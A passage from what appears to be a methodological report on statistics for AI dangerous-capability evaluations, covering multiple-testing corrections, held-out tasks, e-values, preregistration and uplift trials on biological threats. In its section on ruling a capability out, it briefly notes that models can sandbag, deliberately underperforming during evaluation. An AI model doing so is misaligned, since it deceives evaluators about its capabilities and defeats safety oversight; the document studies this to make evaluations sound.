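Suppose that only one configuration has an effect, with an expected z-score of 3 on 100 tasks. This would happen, for example, if the new model alone passed 20 tasks and the earlier model alone passed 5. The other configurations have no effect and are independent, which is the worst case. The chance of naming the effective configuration is then roughly as follows:

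| Configurations tested | z-score needed | Chance of naming the effective one | Tasks needed to restore a 91% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 91% | 100 |
| 8 | 2.49 | 70% | 164 |
| 24 | 2.86 | 56% | 197 |
| 48 | 3.07 | 47% | 218 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 39% | 239 |

Going from one configuration to 24 roughly doubles the number of tasks needed, but going from 24 to 48 adds only about a tenth. An evaluator should therefore include a scaffold with a realistic chance of eliciting the capability, because the evaluation would otherwise miss whatever only that scaffold can elicit. Rewording a prompt that already works badly is a poor use of those runs.

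Family-wise error control loses less power when configurations are correlated. De Santis and colleagues found in a simulation that flipping signs jointly gave a meaningful gain in power when the tests were strongly correlated.

The gain was much smaller in the simulations for evalstats. These compared between three and 20 conditions with one another, using artificial scores designed to resemble evaluation results and samples from real benchmarks. Here the error rate is the family-wise error rate, and power is the share of cases in which the method separated the truly best condition from every other one:

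| Correction | Artificial pass/fail scores: error, power | Artificial graded scores: error, power | Real pass/fail benchmarks: error, power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 2.3%, 21.9% | 3.1%, 40.5% | 2.0%, 13.4% |
| maxT, single step, bootstrap | 3.5%, 21.9% | 4.0%, 40.4% | 4.2%, 12.7% |
| Romano–Wolf (step-down maxT, bootstrap) | 3.5%, 22.8% | 4.0%, 41.5% | 4.2%, 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young (permutation) | 4.6%, 22.9% | 4.9%, 41.6% | 3.8%, 14.4% |

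The joint methods used more of the permitted 5%, but the best of them gained only about one percentage point of power over Holm's correction. This may be partly because power was measured as the ability to separate the best condition from all the others. That requires detecting even the smallest difference, and step-down methods, including Holm's, correct less as they reject more hypotheses. The result also comes from comparisons among all conditions, whereas comparisons of 24 configurations with one reference condition may be more strongly correlated, especially when two scoring rules grade the same outputs. An evaluator with a few dissimilar configurations would lose little power by using Holm's correction.

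Joint methods based on the bootstrap can also fail when successes are rare. On real pass/fail benchmarks with only ten tasks, the two bootstrap methods had a family-wise error rate of 7.8%, compared with 2.7% for the permutation method and 0.4% for Holm's correction. The paper advises against the Romano–Wolf method with fewer than 30 tasks, or when any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. That warning applies to a dangerous-capability evaluation in which the model succeeds on three of 100 tasks. The evaluator could still use Holm's correction with exact tests, but to find a significant difference in one of 24 configurations, she would need at least nine tasks on which the models disagree.

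## Other ways to certify a configuration: fixed thresholds, held-out tasks and sequential search

The joint sign-flipping test requires the evaluator to fix the list of configurations before seeing any results. Elicitation seldom starts from such a list, because evaluators design each new prompt or scaffold in response to the failures of earlier ones. Fischer and Bofill Roig (2022) observe in *The Online Closure Principle* that closed testing, which gives the joint test its guarantee, is often unsuitable for research when some hypotheses are unknown at the start.

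### How a growing list breaks the guarantee

Suppose an evaluator tests 24 configurations, finds nothing significant and writes 24 more. She corrects for 48 tests in the second round, 72 in the third, and so on. Her error rate still rises, because every round is another chance to stop with a false positive. If no configuration has an effect and the tests are independent, the first round gives a false positive about 5% of the time. The second adds about 2.5 percentage points, since its 24 new tests each use a threshold of 0.05/48, and the third adds about 1.7. After ten rounds the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%, and it keeps growing with each further round.

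Counting the configurations also doesn't solve a second problem, that the search tailors them to the tasks. A prompt that she rewrote after reading the failures on 100 tasks will work better on those tasks than on others like them. This problem is worst with scoring rules, because she can apply a new one to outputs she has already read. If she adopts a partial-credit rule because it turns several of the new model's failures into near-passes, the differences between the models are no longer equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sign-flipping test is invalid.

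Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, measured how much a search can overstate the accuracy of the scaffold it selects. They studied automated methods in which a language model writes dozens of scaffolds, scores each on questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, and keeps the best. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of the winning scaffolds fell by more than 10%. A simple scaffold that takes a majority vote among several answers, which no search had selected, fell by only about 5%, so harder questions probably explain part of the drop but not all of it. The winners' accuracy also fell when Gideoni and colleagues ran them ten times instead of three on the original 2024 questions, because the search had partly selected lucky runs.

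They recommend rerunning the top fifth of scaffolds more often before choosing one. This reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers, but the chosen scaffold may still suit the search questions unusually well. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) make the general point in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* that methods for tuning an AI system's settings optimise measured performance but offer no guarantee about the setting they select.

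### Testing on tasks the search never touched

The simplest remedy is to divide the tasks before the search begins:

1. Assign 40 of the 100 tasks at random to a search set and lock the other 60 away.
2. Try any number of prompts, scaffolds and scoring rules on the search set, revising them at will.
3. Write down one configuration.
4. Run both models in that configuration on the 60 held-out tasks, and apply an ordinary sign-flipping test at the 5% level.

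The evaluator needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the held-out results played no part in her choice of configuration. If the configuration she chose has no effect, the test rejects at most 5% of the time, however many prompts she tried. Related tasks have to stay on the same side of the split, or the search set will contain information about the held-out tasks.

This freedom reduces statistical power. In the earlier example with an effect in only one of 24 independent configurations, a corrected test on all 100 tasks identifies that configuration 56% of the time. If the evaluator instead uses 40 tasks for the search and 60 for the test, the effective configuration has the best score on the search set only about half the time. When it does, the test detects it 75% of the time, so she identifies it in about 37% of evaluations. She can raise this to about 43% by testing the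 best three configurations and correcting for three tests. Holding tasks back is therefore a poor choice when the list of configurations is fixed, but it is useful when an open-ended search can find a configuration that no list drawn up in advance would have contained.

The evaluator can use the held-out tasks at the full 5% level only once. If the test fails and she tries again with a better prompt, she gets a second chance to pass. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, describe a simple way to account for such chances, called alpha-spending. The evaluator divides the 5% into shares fixed in advance, such as 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so she doesn't need to know how many tests she will run. The method works under any dependence between the tests.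 Tian and Ramdas also develop more powerful versions, but these require each p-value to be independent of the others or dependent only on those near it in the sequence. Configurations that share tasks don't meet this requirement.

Alpha-spending assumes that each p-value is valid on its own, so the evaluator must not learn from the held-out tasks between tests. A colleague could run the tests for her and reveal only whether each result was significant. If she stops at the first significant result, she chooses another configuration only when every earlier result was non-significant. The search set therefore determines the whole sequence of configurations she would try, as if she had written it down beforehand.

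### Testing each configuration against a fixed pass rate

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed a method that suits comparisons with a fixed pass rate. They designed it to choose settings for a trained machine-learning model that keep its error rate below a tolerated level. They start from a fixed list of settings, compute a valid p-value for each, and apply any correction that strongly controls the family-wise error rate, so the user may choose freely among the settings that pass.

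For a capability, the direction of the test is reversed. The null hypothesis for each configuration is that its true pass rate is no higher than a threshold, say 10%. If the model passes 12 of 60 tasks, the exact binomial p-value is the probability of 12 or more passes at a true rate of 10%:

p = Σ (60 choose k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to 60, ≈ 0.015.

This is well below 0.05, so the result would be significant if she had chosen the configuration in advance. If she picked it as the best of 24, Holm's correction compares the p-value with 0.05/24, or about 0.002, and she cannot name the configuration as exceeding the threshold. She would need 14 passes, compared with 11 for a single configuration. A configuration with a true pass rate of 20%, twice the threshold, gets at least 11 passes 68% of the time but at least 14 only 31% of the time.

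She can avoid most of this penalty if she has a good idea of which configurations will work. In fixed-sequence testing, she puts the configurations in order before seeing the data, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. To make any false claim, she has to reject the first true null hypothesis in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time. Twelve passes are enough if every earlier configuration also succeeds. But if the configuration with 12 passes is fifth and the third has only nine, she never tests the fifth.

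A testing graph is a compromise between the two. The evaluator divides the 5% among some configurations at the start and specifies where each share goes if its configuration passes. She might give 2.5% to each of her two favourite prompts with the five-attempt scaffold and the fixed checks. Twelve passes would be enough for either prompt, since the p-value of 0.015 is below 0.025. The successful prompt's share would then move to the same prompt under the judge model. Holm's correction and fixed-sequence testing are both special cases of testing graphs.

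The order or the graph has to come from somewhere other than the test data. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) takes it partly from a held-out split. Its system answers a question with a language model alone, looks up documents if the model is uncertain, and declines to answer if it is still uncertain. To set the two uncertainty thresholds, the researchers used 40% of the calibration data to pick a starting point on a grid and the other 60% for the formal tests. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the error at the chosen thresholds exceeded the target in fewer than 10% of random splits of a trivia benchmark.

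Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply learn-then-test to language-model configurations in a procedure called Redline. They look for the fastest configuration that rarely gets a prompt wrong when the standard one gets it right. They use exact binomial p-values with Holm's correction because the configurations share prompts, so the tests depend on one another in unknown ways. They used fixed-sequence testing only as a secondary method because the risk did not change steadily along their list of configurations. An evaluator could similarly be wrong to expect that more elaborate scaffolds always do better.

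Their work also shows that a narrow margin requires a lot of data. With eight configurations and a tolerated rate of 5%, a configuration whose true rate is 3% needs about 1,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. The guarantee assumes that the prompts are a random sample of those the system will receive in use. If the tasks are hand-picked but the runs are independent, the binomial test is still safe for a claim about the average pass rate on those tasks. This is because differences in difficulty make the number of passes less variable than under a binomial distribution.

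Lee and colleagues measure the probability that the standard set-up succeeds and the faster one fails. An evaluator could reverse this measure and test how often the new model passes a task that the earlier one fails, which would reveal new skills even when the average is unchanged. She would have to set the threshold above the rate expected by chance, which is a quarter of the tasks for two identical models that each pass half the time.

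### E-values and the freedom to keep testing

An evaluator who sees a promising but inconclusive result will want to run more tasks. With ordinary p-values, checking after each new batch raises the chance of a false positive, just as adding configurations does. E-values are measures of evidence that allow such checks. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Its probability of reaching 20 is then at most 5%, so rejecting the null when it reaches 20 gives a test at the 5% level.

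A bet shows how one works. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true pass rate is 20% and not 10%. Each pass multiplies her stake by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each fail multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so she cannot expect to gain. After 12 passes and 48 fails, the stake is

2¹² × (0.8/0.9)⁴⁸ ≈ 14.4.

Her stake is below 20, even though the p-value for the same data is 0.015. But she may continue testing, and if the model passes the next task, her stake doubles to about 28.7 and she can stop and claim that the pass rate is above 10%. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that her stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often she checks.

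Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, extend this to many configurations by closed testing. In the simplest version, the evaluator averages the e-values in every group of configurations, and names a configuration only if every group that contains it averages at least 20. This gives strong control under any dependence between configurations, and it holds at every moment of a continuing evaluation. When the other 23 configurations have e-values near zero, the best one needs an e-value of about 480. These are the numbers of passes in 60 tasks that the evaluator needs to claim a pass rate above 10%:

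| Evidence | One configuration chosen in advance | Best of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial p-value, with Holm's correction for 24 | 11 | 14 |
| E-value that bets on 20%, with closed testing for 24 | 13 | 17 |

Hartog and Lei acknowledge that even the best e-values can be much less powerful than p-values when the number of observations is fixed and good p-values are available.

Their method also takes the set of hypotheses as given, so an evaluator can keep adding tasks but not new configurations. *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) covers hypotheses that arrive one at a time. It studies methods that give a lower bound on the number of real effects in any set a researcher picks after seeing the data, and proves that the methods that cannot be improved on use e-values. Applying such a method to elicitation would require an e-value for each new prompt that is valid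 given everything the evaluator had already seen. Running fresh tasks for each prompt would provide this, but it would be expensive.

Rognon-Vael and Rossell tested how e-values perform in multiverse analysis. In their simulations with yes/no outcomes, four kinds of e-value were very conservative, giving false positives at most 0.6% of the time at an intended level of 5%. With several outcomes and treatments, they used e-values to control the false discovery rate and compared them with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a method based on p-values that also allows any dependence. Power was similar, though slightly higher for the p-values with 25 hypotheses and 1,000 observations and for the e-values with 100 hypotheses and 10,000 observations. Rognon-Vael and Rossell conclude that e-values bring limited benefits for this purpose and are mainly useful for combining evidence.

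Multiplying e-values from independent data sets gives another e-value. If one team obtains an e-value of 5 for a configuration and a second team, on seeing this, decides to run the same configuration on its own tasks and obtains 6, the combined e-value is 30. This requires the first team to have chosen the configuration in advance. If the 5 was the highest of 24 e-values, selection inflates both it and the product.

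The false discovery rate is a weaker standard than the family-wise error rate, and the two can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the eight five-attempt configurations each have an e-value of 60 and the other 16 have e-values near zero. The usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate reports the k configurations with the largest e-values if k times the smallest of those e-values, divided by 24, is at least 20. Here 8 × 60/24 = 20, so it reports all eight. Closed testing reports none, because the average e-value of a group containing one of the eight and the 16 weak configurations is about 3.5 (60/17), well below 20. Rognon-Vael and Rossell warn that repeating the procedure after each new batch of data does not control the false discovery rate overall.

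### Registering the plan before the results exist

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. In Vaccaro's template for AI experiments, researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for discarding malformed answers. If they plan to try several prompts, they list them all beforehand and report every result. They may also register a multiverse together with the rule for combining its results. This provides the fixed list that the joint sign-flipping test requires.

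The template allows some adaptation. For example, a researcher may write that she will allow 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. An evaluator could register elicitation rules in the same way, such as adding a second tool if the model fails more than half the tasks at a particular step. To keep a simple guarantee, she would list every configuration the rules could produce and correct for all of them.

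Vaccaro rejects the objection that cheap experiments make preregistration pointless, because their low cost makes a long search easy. A harder objection is that a researcher can search first and register only the configuration that worked. The template calls for her to disclose how many prompts and models she tried, but this relies on her honesty. Even an honest disclosure does not make the p-value valid if she reuses the tasks and the model from the search.

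Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a commitment that is harder to evade. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a precise definition of which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot have tuned their prompts to that model.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-generated, and none were. In the other, it judged which of two days in each of 100 food diaries had fewer calories, and the correct answer was the later day about half the time. They ran 11 configurations on 20 models and counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or picked the later day in at least 53% of the diaries. With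 the next model, the false effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a test they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared.

The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of lucky results would disappear on a second try with independent guesses, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. They calculated that a significant result would require 59%, and only two combinations of model and configuration reached that. The experiment supports the protocol's logic but provides little evidence about how often a strong, deliberately tuned effect carries over from one model to the next. Thomas and colleagues also checked whether real effects survive and found that the next model detected them about as often as the same model did on resampled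 diaries.

Over the ten months studied, the wait for the next eligible model averaged only about two weeks. For dangerous capabilities, the greater difficulty is that the evaluator usually has to reach a conclusion about the current model. A developer can adapt the idea by using earlier models to settle the list of configurations, then running the whole list as soon as the new model is ready. The joint sign-flipping test is then available on the first day. This protects against false alarms but risks missing a real capability, because prompts tuned to an older model may not bring out what the new one can do.

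### What each method requires

| Method | What the evaluator fixes before seeing the test results | Dependence it tolerates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint sign-flipping test | The full list of configurations | Any between configurations; related tasks flip together | The threshold rises as the list grows |
| Held-out tasks | The split, then one configuration | Any between the configurations she searched; held-out tasks must be unrelated to search tasks | Fewer tasks for the final test |
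| Learn-then-test with Holm's correction | The list and the pass-rate threshold | Any between configurations; results on different tasks must be independent | Large samples when the pass rate is near the threshold |
| Learn-then-test in a fixed order | The list, the threshold and the order | The same | One failure ends the testing |
| E-values with closed testing | The list and the bets | Any between configurations; each bet must be fair given earlier results | More passes needed for the same claim |
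| Registration for the next model | The configurations, the analysis and the eligible models | Depends on the test she registers | Waiting, and no conclusion about the current model |

If the list of configurations is fixed in advance and there are only 100 tasks, the evaluator does best to keep all the tasks together and correct for the whole list. An open-ended search requires tasks that were not used in the search. She can reserve these at the start or write new ones after choosing the configuration, which ensures that nobody could have tuned a prompt to them. The new tasks must cover the same kinds of problem and use the same scoring criteria as the originals, because otherwise an author who knows the winning configuration could unintentionally favour it.

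## Claims that a capability is present and claims that it is absent

The methods described so far all limit false alarms. A safety decision may depend more on the chance of missing a danger, and correcting for many configurations raises that chance. Suppose a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect an effect in one configuration. With 24 configurations, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, so each is run at about the 0.2% level. Power in that configuration falls to about 35%, so the chance of missing the effect rises from 20% to about 65%.

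The loss matters less when the capability appears in several configurations. If eight of the 24 configurations have an effect of this size and the tests are independent, the corrected procedure detects at least one of them 97% of the time. It is most likely to miss a dangerous capability that only a single prompt or scaffold brings out.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

OpenAI, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), argued that false negatives may do much more harm than false positives when a test is meant to warn of danger. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, agree, and recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, with lenient corrections for multiple testing. They also recommend publishing raw and corrected p-values together, because a strict correction can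 hide a real risk.

How lenient a correction should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models. In 900 of them no configuration has an effect, and in the other 100 exactly one of the 24 does. The tests are independent and have 80% power before correction. An evaluation raises an alarm if any configuration is significant:

| Rule | False alarms among 900 harmless models | Misses among 100 dangerous models |
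|---|---|---|
| Each test at 5%, no correction | 637 | 6 |
| Bonferroni, family-wise level 20% | 164 | 38 |
| Bonferroni, family-wise level 5% | 44 | 62 |

Of these three rules, the last is best if a miss is less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The 20% level is best if a miss is between five and 15 times as bad, and uncorrected testing is best above that. If dangerous models were rarer, a miss would have to be even worse relative to a false alarm to justify the lenient rules.

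When uncorrected testing flags 71% of harmless models, a positive result carries little information, and it doesn't show which configuration works. An evaluator could instead set two significance levels in advance. A result at a family-wise level of 20% might trigger precautions and more testing, while a claim that a particular configuration works would still have to meet the 5% level.

### Whether individual claims need a correction

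Some researchers think evaluators could often avoid this loss of power altogether. The psychologist Mark Rubin has long argued that many corrections address claims that researchers are not making. Rubin (2021) distinguishes disjunction, conjunction and individual testing. A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several effects exists. Any significant test is enough to support it, so each test adds a chance of error. A conjunction is a claim that all of the effects exist, which requires every test to be significant. An individual claim rests on a single test. Rubin holds that only disjunctions need a correction.

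Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, gives the example of a researcher who looks for gender differences in attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics and gets p-values of 0.011, 0.979 and 0.150. If she claims a difference for at least one science, she has had three chances to be wrong and should correct for them. If she claims a difference for biology specifically, only the biology test is relevant. Its false-positive rate is 5% however many other subjects she examined, so a correction would reduce her power without any benefit.

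Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, extends the argument to researchers who run many tests and report only the significant ones. He compares them to officials who test 20 athletes for drugs and announce the one positive result. He argues that searching through the results does not make that athlete's test less accurate. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, whom Rubin quotes, argues instead that the search is part of the procedure. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, a researcher who reports every significant result will report at least one false positive 64% of the time.

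The statistician Jelle Goeman, who developed much of the theory of closed testing, rejects Rubin's account of what a correction is for. In *Review of "When to Adjust Alpha During Multiple Testing"* (2022), he points out that family-wise error covers any mixture of real and absent effects, as well as the case where no effect is real. His example comes from a cartoon in which scientists test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link to acne. If two colours really cause acne, uncorrected tests still have a 60% chance of producing at least one false claim about the other 18. Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical, because it would allow a researcher to claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, although the second claim follows from the first.

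Rubin and Goeman are closer on practice than this suggests. Goeman accepts that uncorrected tests might be defensible if a researcher presented all 20 results side by side with equal emphasis, but he objects to singling out the significant one. An evaluator who reports the best of 24 configurations does this. Her claim is about one configuration, but she would have made the same kind of claim about whichever scored highest, so in effect she is reporting that at least one worked. False claims will appear in such reports at the family-wise rate. A rule that adds safeguards when any configuration shows the capability is also a disjunction, so it needs a correction even by Rubin's standard.

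Rubin is right about truly separate questions. An evaluator who tests one biological and one cyber capability, each in a configuration she chose beforehand, can reasonably use the 5% level for each if she reports both results whatever they are. Rubin is wrong, though, that a corrected result supports only the joint claim. A result from a global test does, but Holm's correction and the maxT correction have strong control, so they support claims about particular configurations.

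### Ruling a capability out

Rubin also allows that hiding non-significant results can mislead readers when those results are evidence that an effect is absent. A non-significant result is often no such thing. If the model passes none of 60 tasks, its true pass rate may still be well above zero. The upper confidence bound is the highest pass rate that the data have not ruled out at the 5% level. For zero passes it solves (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, which gives

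p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

A model that passes 4.9% of such tasks would fail all 60 one time in 20. That rate could matter to an attacker who can keep trying, since 20 independent attempts at 4.9% each would produce at least one success 63% of the time. The evaluator would need 299 tasks without a pass to bring the bound below 1%.

To claim that the pass rate is below a threshold in all 24 configurations, an evaluator needs an upper bound below the threshold in every one. This is an intersection-union test, for which Rubin cites a 1982 paper by Roger Berger. The null hypothesis is that at least one configuration reaches the threshold. The evaluator needs no correction for multiple testing, just as she needs none to claim an improvement in all 24.

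Requiring every test to succeed reduces power. If each of 24 independent tests has a 90% chance of clearing its configuration, all of them succeed only 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). For an 80% chance of clearing the whole list, each test needs about 99% power. Dependence between the tests raises the chance that all of them succeed, because configurations that fail on the same tasks tend to clear the threshold together.

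The small number of tasks, more than the number of configurations, makes absence hard to show. With 60 tasks and a threshold of 10%, a configuration clears the threshold only if the model solves at most one task, because solving two gives a p-value of 0.053. If the true pass rate is 1% everywhere, each configuration has an 88% chance of clearing the threshold, but 24 independent configurations have less than a 5% chance of all clearing it. With 200 tasks, a configuration clears the threshold if the model solves up to 12, and all 24 will clear it more than 99% of the time even at a true rate of 2%.

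When every configuration uses the same number of tasks, only the one with the most passes matters, because the bounds for all the others are lower. Selecting the best of 24 scores errs on the side of caution, because luck tends to inflate that score, which makes it too easy to claim that a capability is present and harder to claim that it is absent.

The two kinds of claim also create opposite incentives. Adding useless configurations makes it harder to show that a capability is present, because the standard for significance becomes stricter, but these configurations easily pass a test for absence. A developer who wants a reassuring report could add 50 weak prompts and truthfully announce that none of 74 configurations reached the threshold. A long list of configurations is therefore poor evidence of safety, and readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried to find one that works.

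Statistical tests cover only the configurations that were tried, so a valid bound for 24 configurations does not rule out higher performance with a better scaffold. Weak elicitation is therefore a serious fault in a published finding of safety. The bound also assumes that the model performed to the best of its ability. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability during an evaluation. If a model did so, adding tasks would only measure its reduced performance more precisely.

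### Equivalence testing

Many capability claims compare the new model with an earlier one instead of a fixed threshold. To support a claim of no meaningful difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in particular the procedure of two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose it is five percentage points.
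2. Test the hypothesis that the new model is at least five points better.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is at least five points worse.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This is an intersection-union test with two parts, so it needs no correction either. It gives the same result as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator can skip step 3 because she doesn't need to show that the new model is not worse.

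Suppose that, on 100 tasks, the new model passes 10 that the earlier one fails, and the earlier one passes 8 that the new one fails. The difference is two points, and McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 9 points, so the data are compatible with an improvement nearly twice as large as the five-point margin and do not show that the models are equally capable. If 1,000 tasks gave the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 4.2 points, and the evaluator could rule out a five-point improvement.

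These intervals rely on large-sample approximations. In a small evaluation, subtracting a margin from pass/fail differences removes the symmetry that the sign-flipping test needs. The margin can't be derived statistically, so the evaluator has to choose it by judging risk, and has to do so before seeing the interval. An evaluator who saw an upper limit of nine points and then chose a margin of ten could claim to have shown equivalence from the first 100 tasks.

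### The dispute over GPT-4 and biological threats

In 2024, OpenAI published a trial that led to a public argument about both its correction for multiple comparisons and its claim of safety. The trial measured uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance. Half of the 50 biology experts and half of the 50 students could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI compared the groups on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty.

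Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for every outcome, task and group, and found no significant difference after a Bonferroni correction. Correcting for all 50 tests (five outcomes, five tasks and two groups) would set the threshold at 0.001. With 25 people in each condition, a test at that threshold needs a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations to have 80% power, compared with 0.7 for a single test at 5%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without a correction.

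Citing that footnote, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for fishing expeditions with no clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the opposite of p-hacking and made a real effect disappear. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the use of the correction as the core objection to the study.

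Marcus is right that a single question fixed in advance needs no correction. But OpenAI measured five outcomes in two groups and did not say that it had chosen total accuracy as a primary outcome before seeing the data. The uncorrected test is right only if total accuracy was the question from the start, rather than singled out afterwards as the most striking result, and a registered plan would have shown which was the case. Either way, the 50 corrected tests were a poor way to find out whether GPT-4 helped overall, because small gains spread over many tasks can be clear in a total or a global test but undetectable in each task separately.

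Some of Marcus's supporting evidence is weaker than he suggests. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, which he compares to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did all five tasks, so a slightly stronger group would tend to lead on every one. He also points to the formulation task, where four of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. That difference has a one-sided p-value of 0.17 in Fisher's exact test.

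His other objection holds whichever correction is right. A study cannot establish that there is no effect by failing to find one, and this study was small. OpenAI summarized the result by saying that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". That is a claim about an upper bound, which a non-significant test does not establish. If the experts' gain of 0.88 points had only just reached significance in an uncorrected test, the upper bound of its confidence interval would be about twice the gain, or 1.8 points. OpenAI was more careful elsewhere in the publication, where it acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, that GPT-4 may help experts find such information, and that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous.

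### Later uplift trials

Several later trials reported less than OpenAI did. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public results on harmful tasks, including OpenAI's. For four of them, Anthropic or Meta stated that the difference was not significant but gave no figures. Two of these came from trials with only eight or ten people per condition. Without an estimate and its uncertainty, a reader cannot calculate an upper bound, so these results are almost no evidence that a capability is absent.

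Even where developers gave figures, statistical significance alone is a poor guide to whether a capability is present. In an Anthropic trial on planning how to acquire bioweapons, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without AI, and the difference was significant. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.7, which was not significant, but a 70% gain is hardly evidence that the model gives no help.

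The largest laboratory trial avoided the dispute over total accuracy by preregistering a single primary outcome. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus. All had internet access, and about half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, which was the primary outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (p = 0.759).

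Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of a concerning effect. The interval excludes an increase that large, so by that standard the trial is evidence of absence. But the interval includes a twofold increase, so if that would be dangerous, the trial is inconclusive.

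After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks while allowing the effect to differ between them. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is more informative than a list of non-significant tests because it shows that some benefit is likely (85.5% probability under the model) and that a very large average benefit is unlikely. The estimate is for a typical task, though, so AI could still help much more with one particular step.

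The results for individual tasks raise the question of correction again. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cell cultures, compared with 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). The gap was wider among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025), and Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance on this task. However, they tested four tasks separately, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise the smaller p-value to 0.10. Cell culture stands out because it had the strongest result of the four, so the finding is a good reason for another trial but does not yet securely show that AI helps with this task.

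The upper bounds also apply only to the way these novices used these models. The novices had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as estimates of the worst case or of what people could do with additional scaffolds and tools.

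## Experiments that vary the prompt, the scaffold and the scoring rule

A few researchers have measured how much the configuration matters by changing one part of it while keeping the questions the same. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), one of the largest of these experiments, put the same questions to six leading models in four set-ups and scored 60,112 responses. The questions test for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds) and refusal, not dangerous capabilities, but the experiment shows how much a model's score can change with the set-up.

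### Six models in four set-ups

In the direct set-up, the model answers in a single call. The other three set-ups are scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent scaffold asks a second copy of the model to criticise the answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each one in a separate call, and combine the answers in a final call.

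The models were the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. With 2,617 questions, the full design called for 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because the provider had used an older Gemini model for the sycophancy questions.

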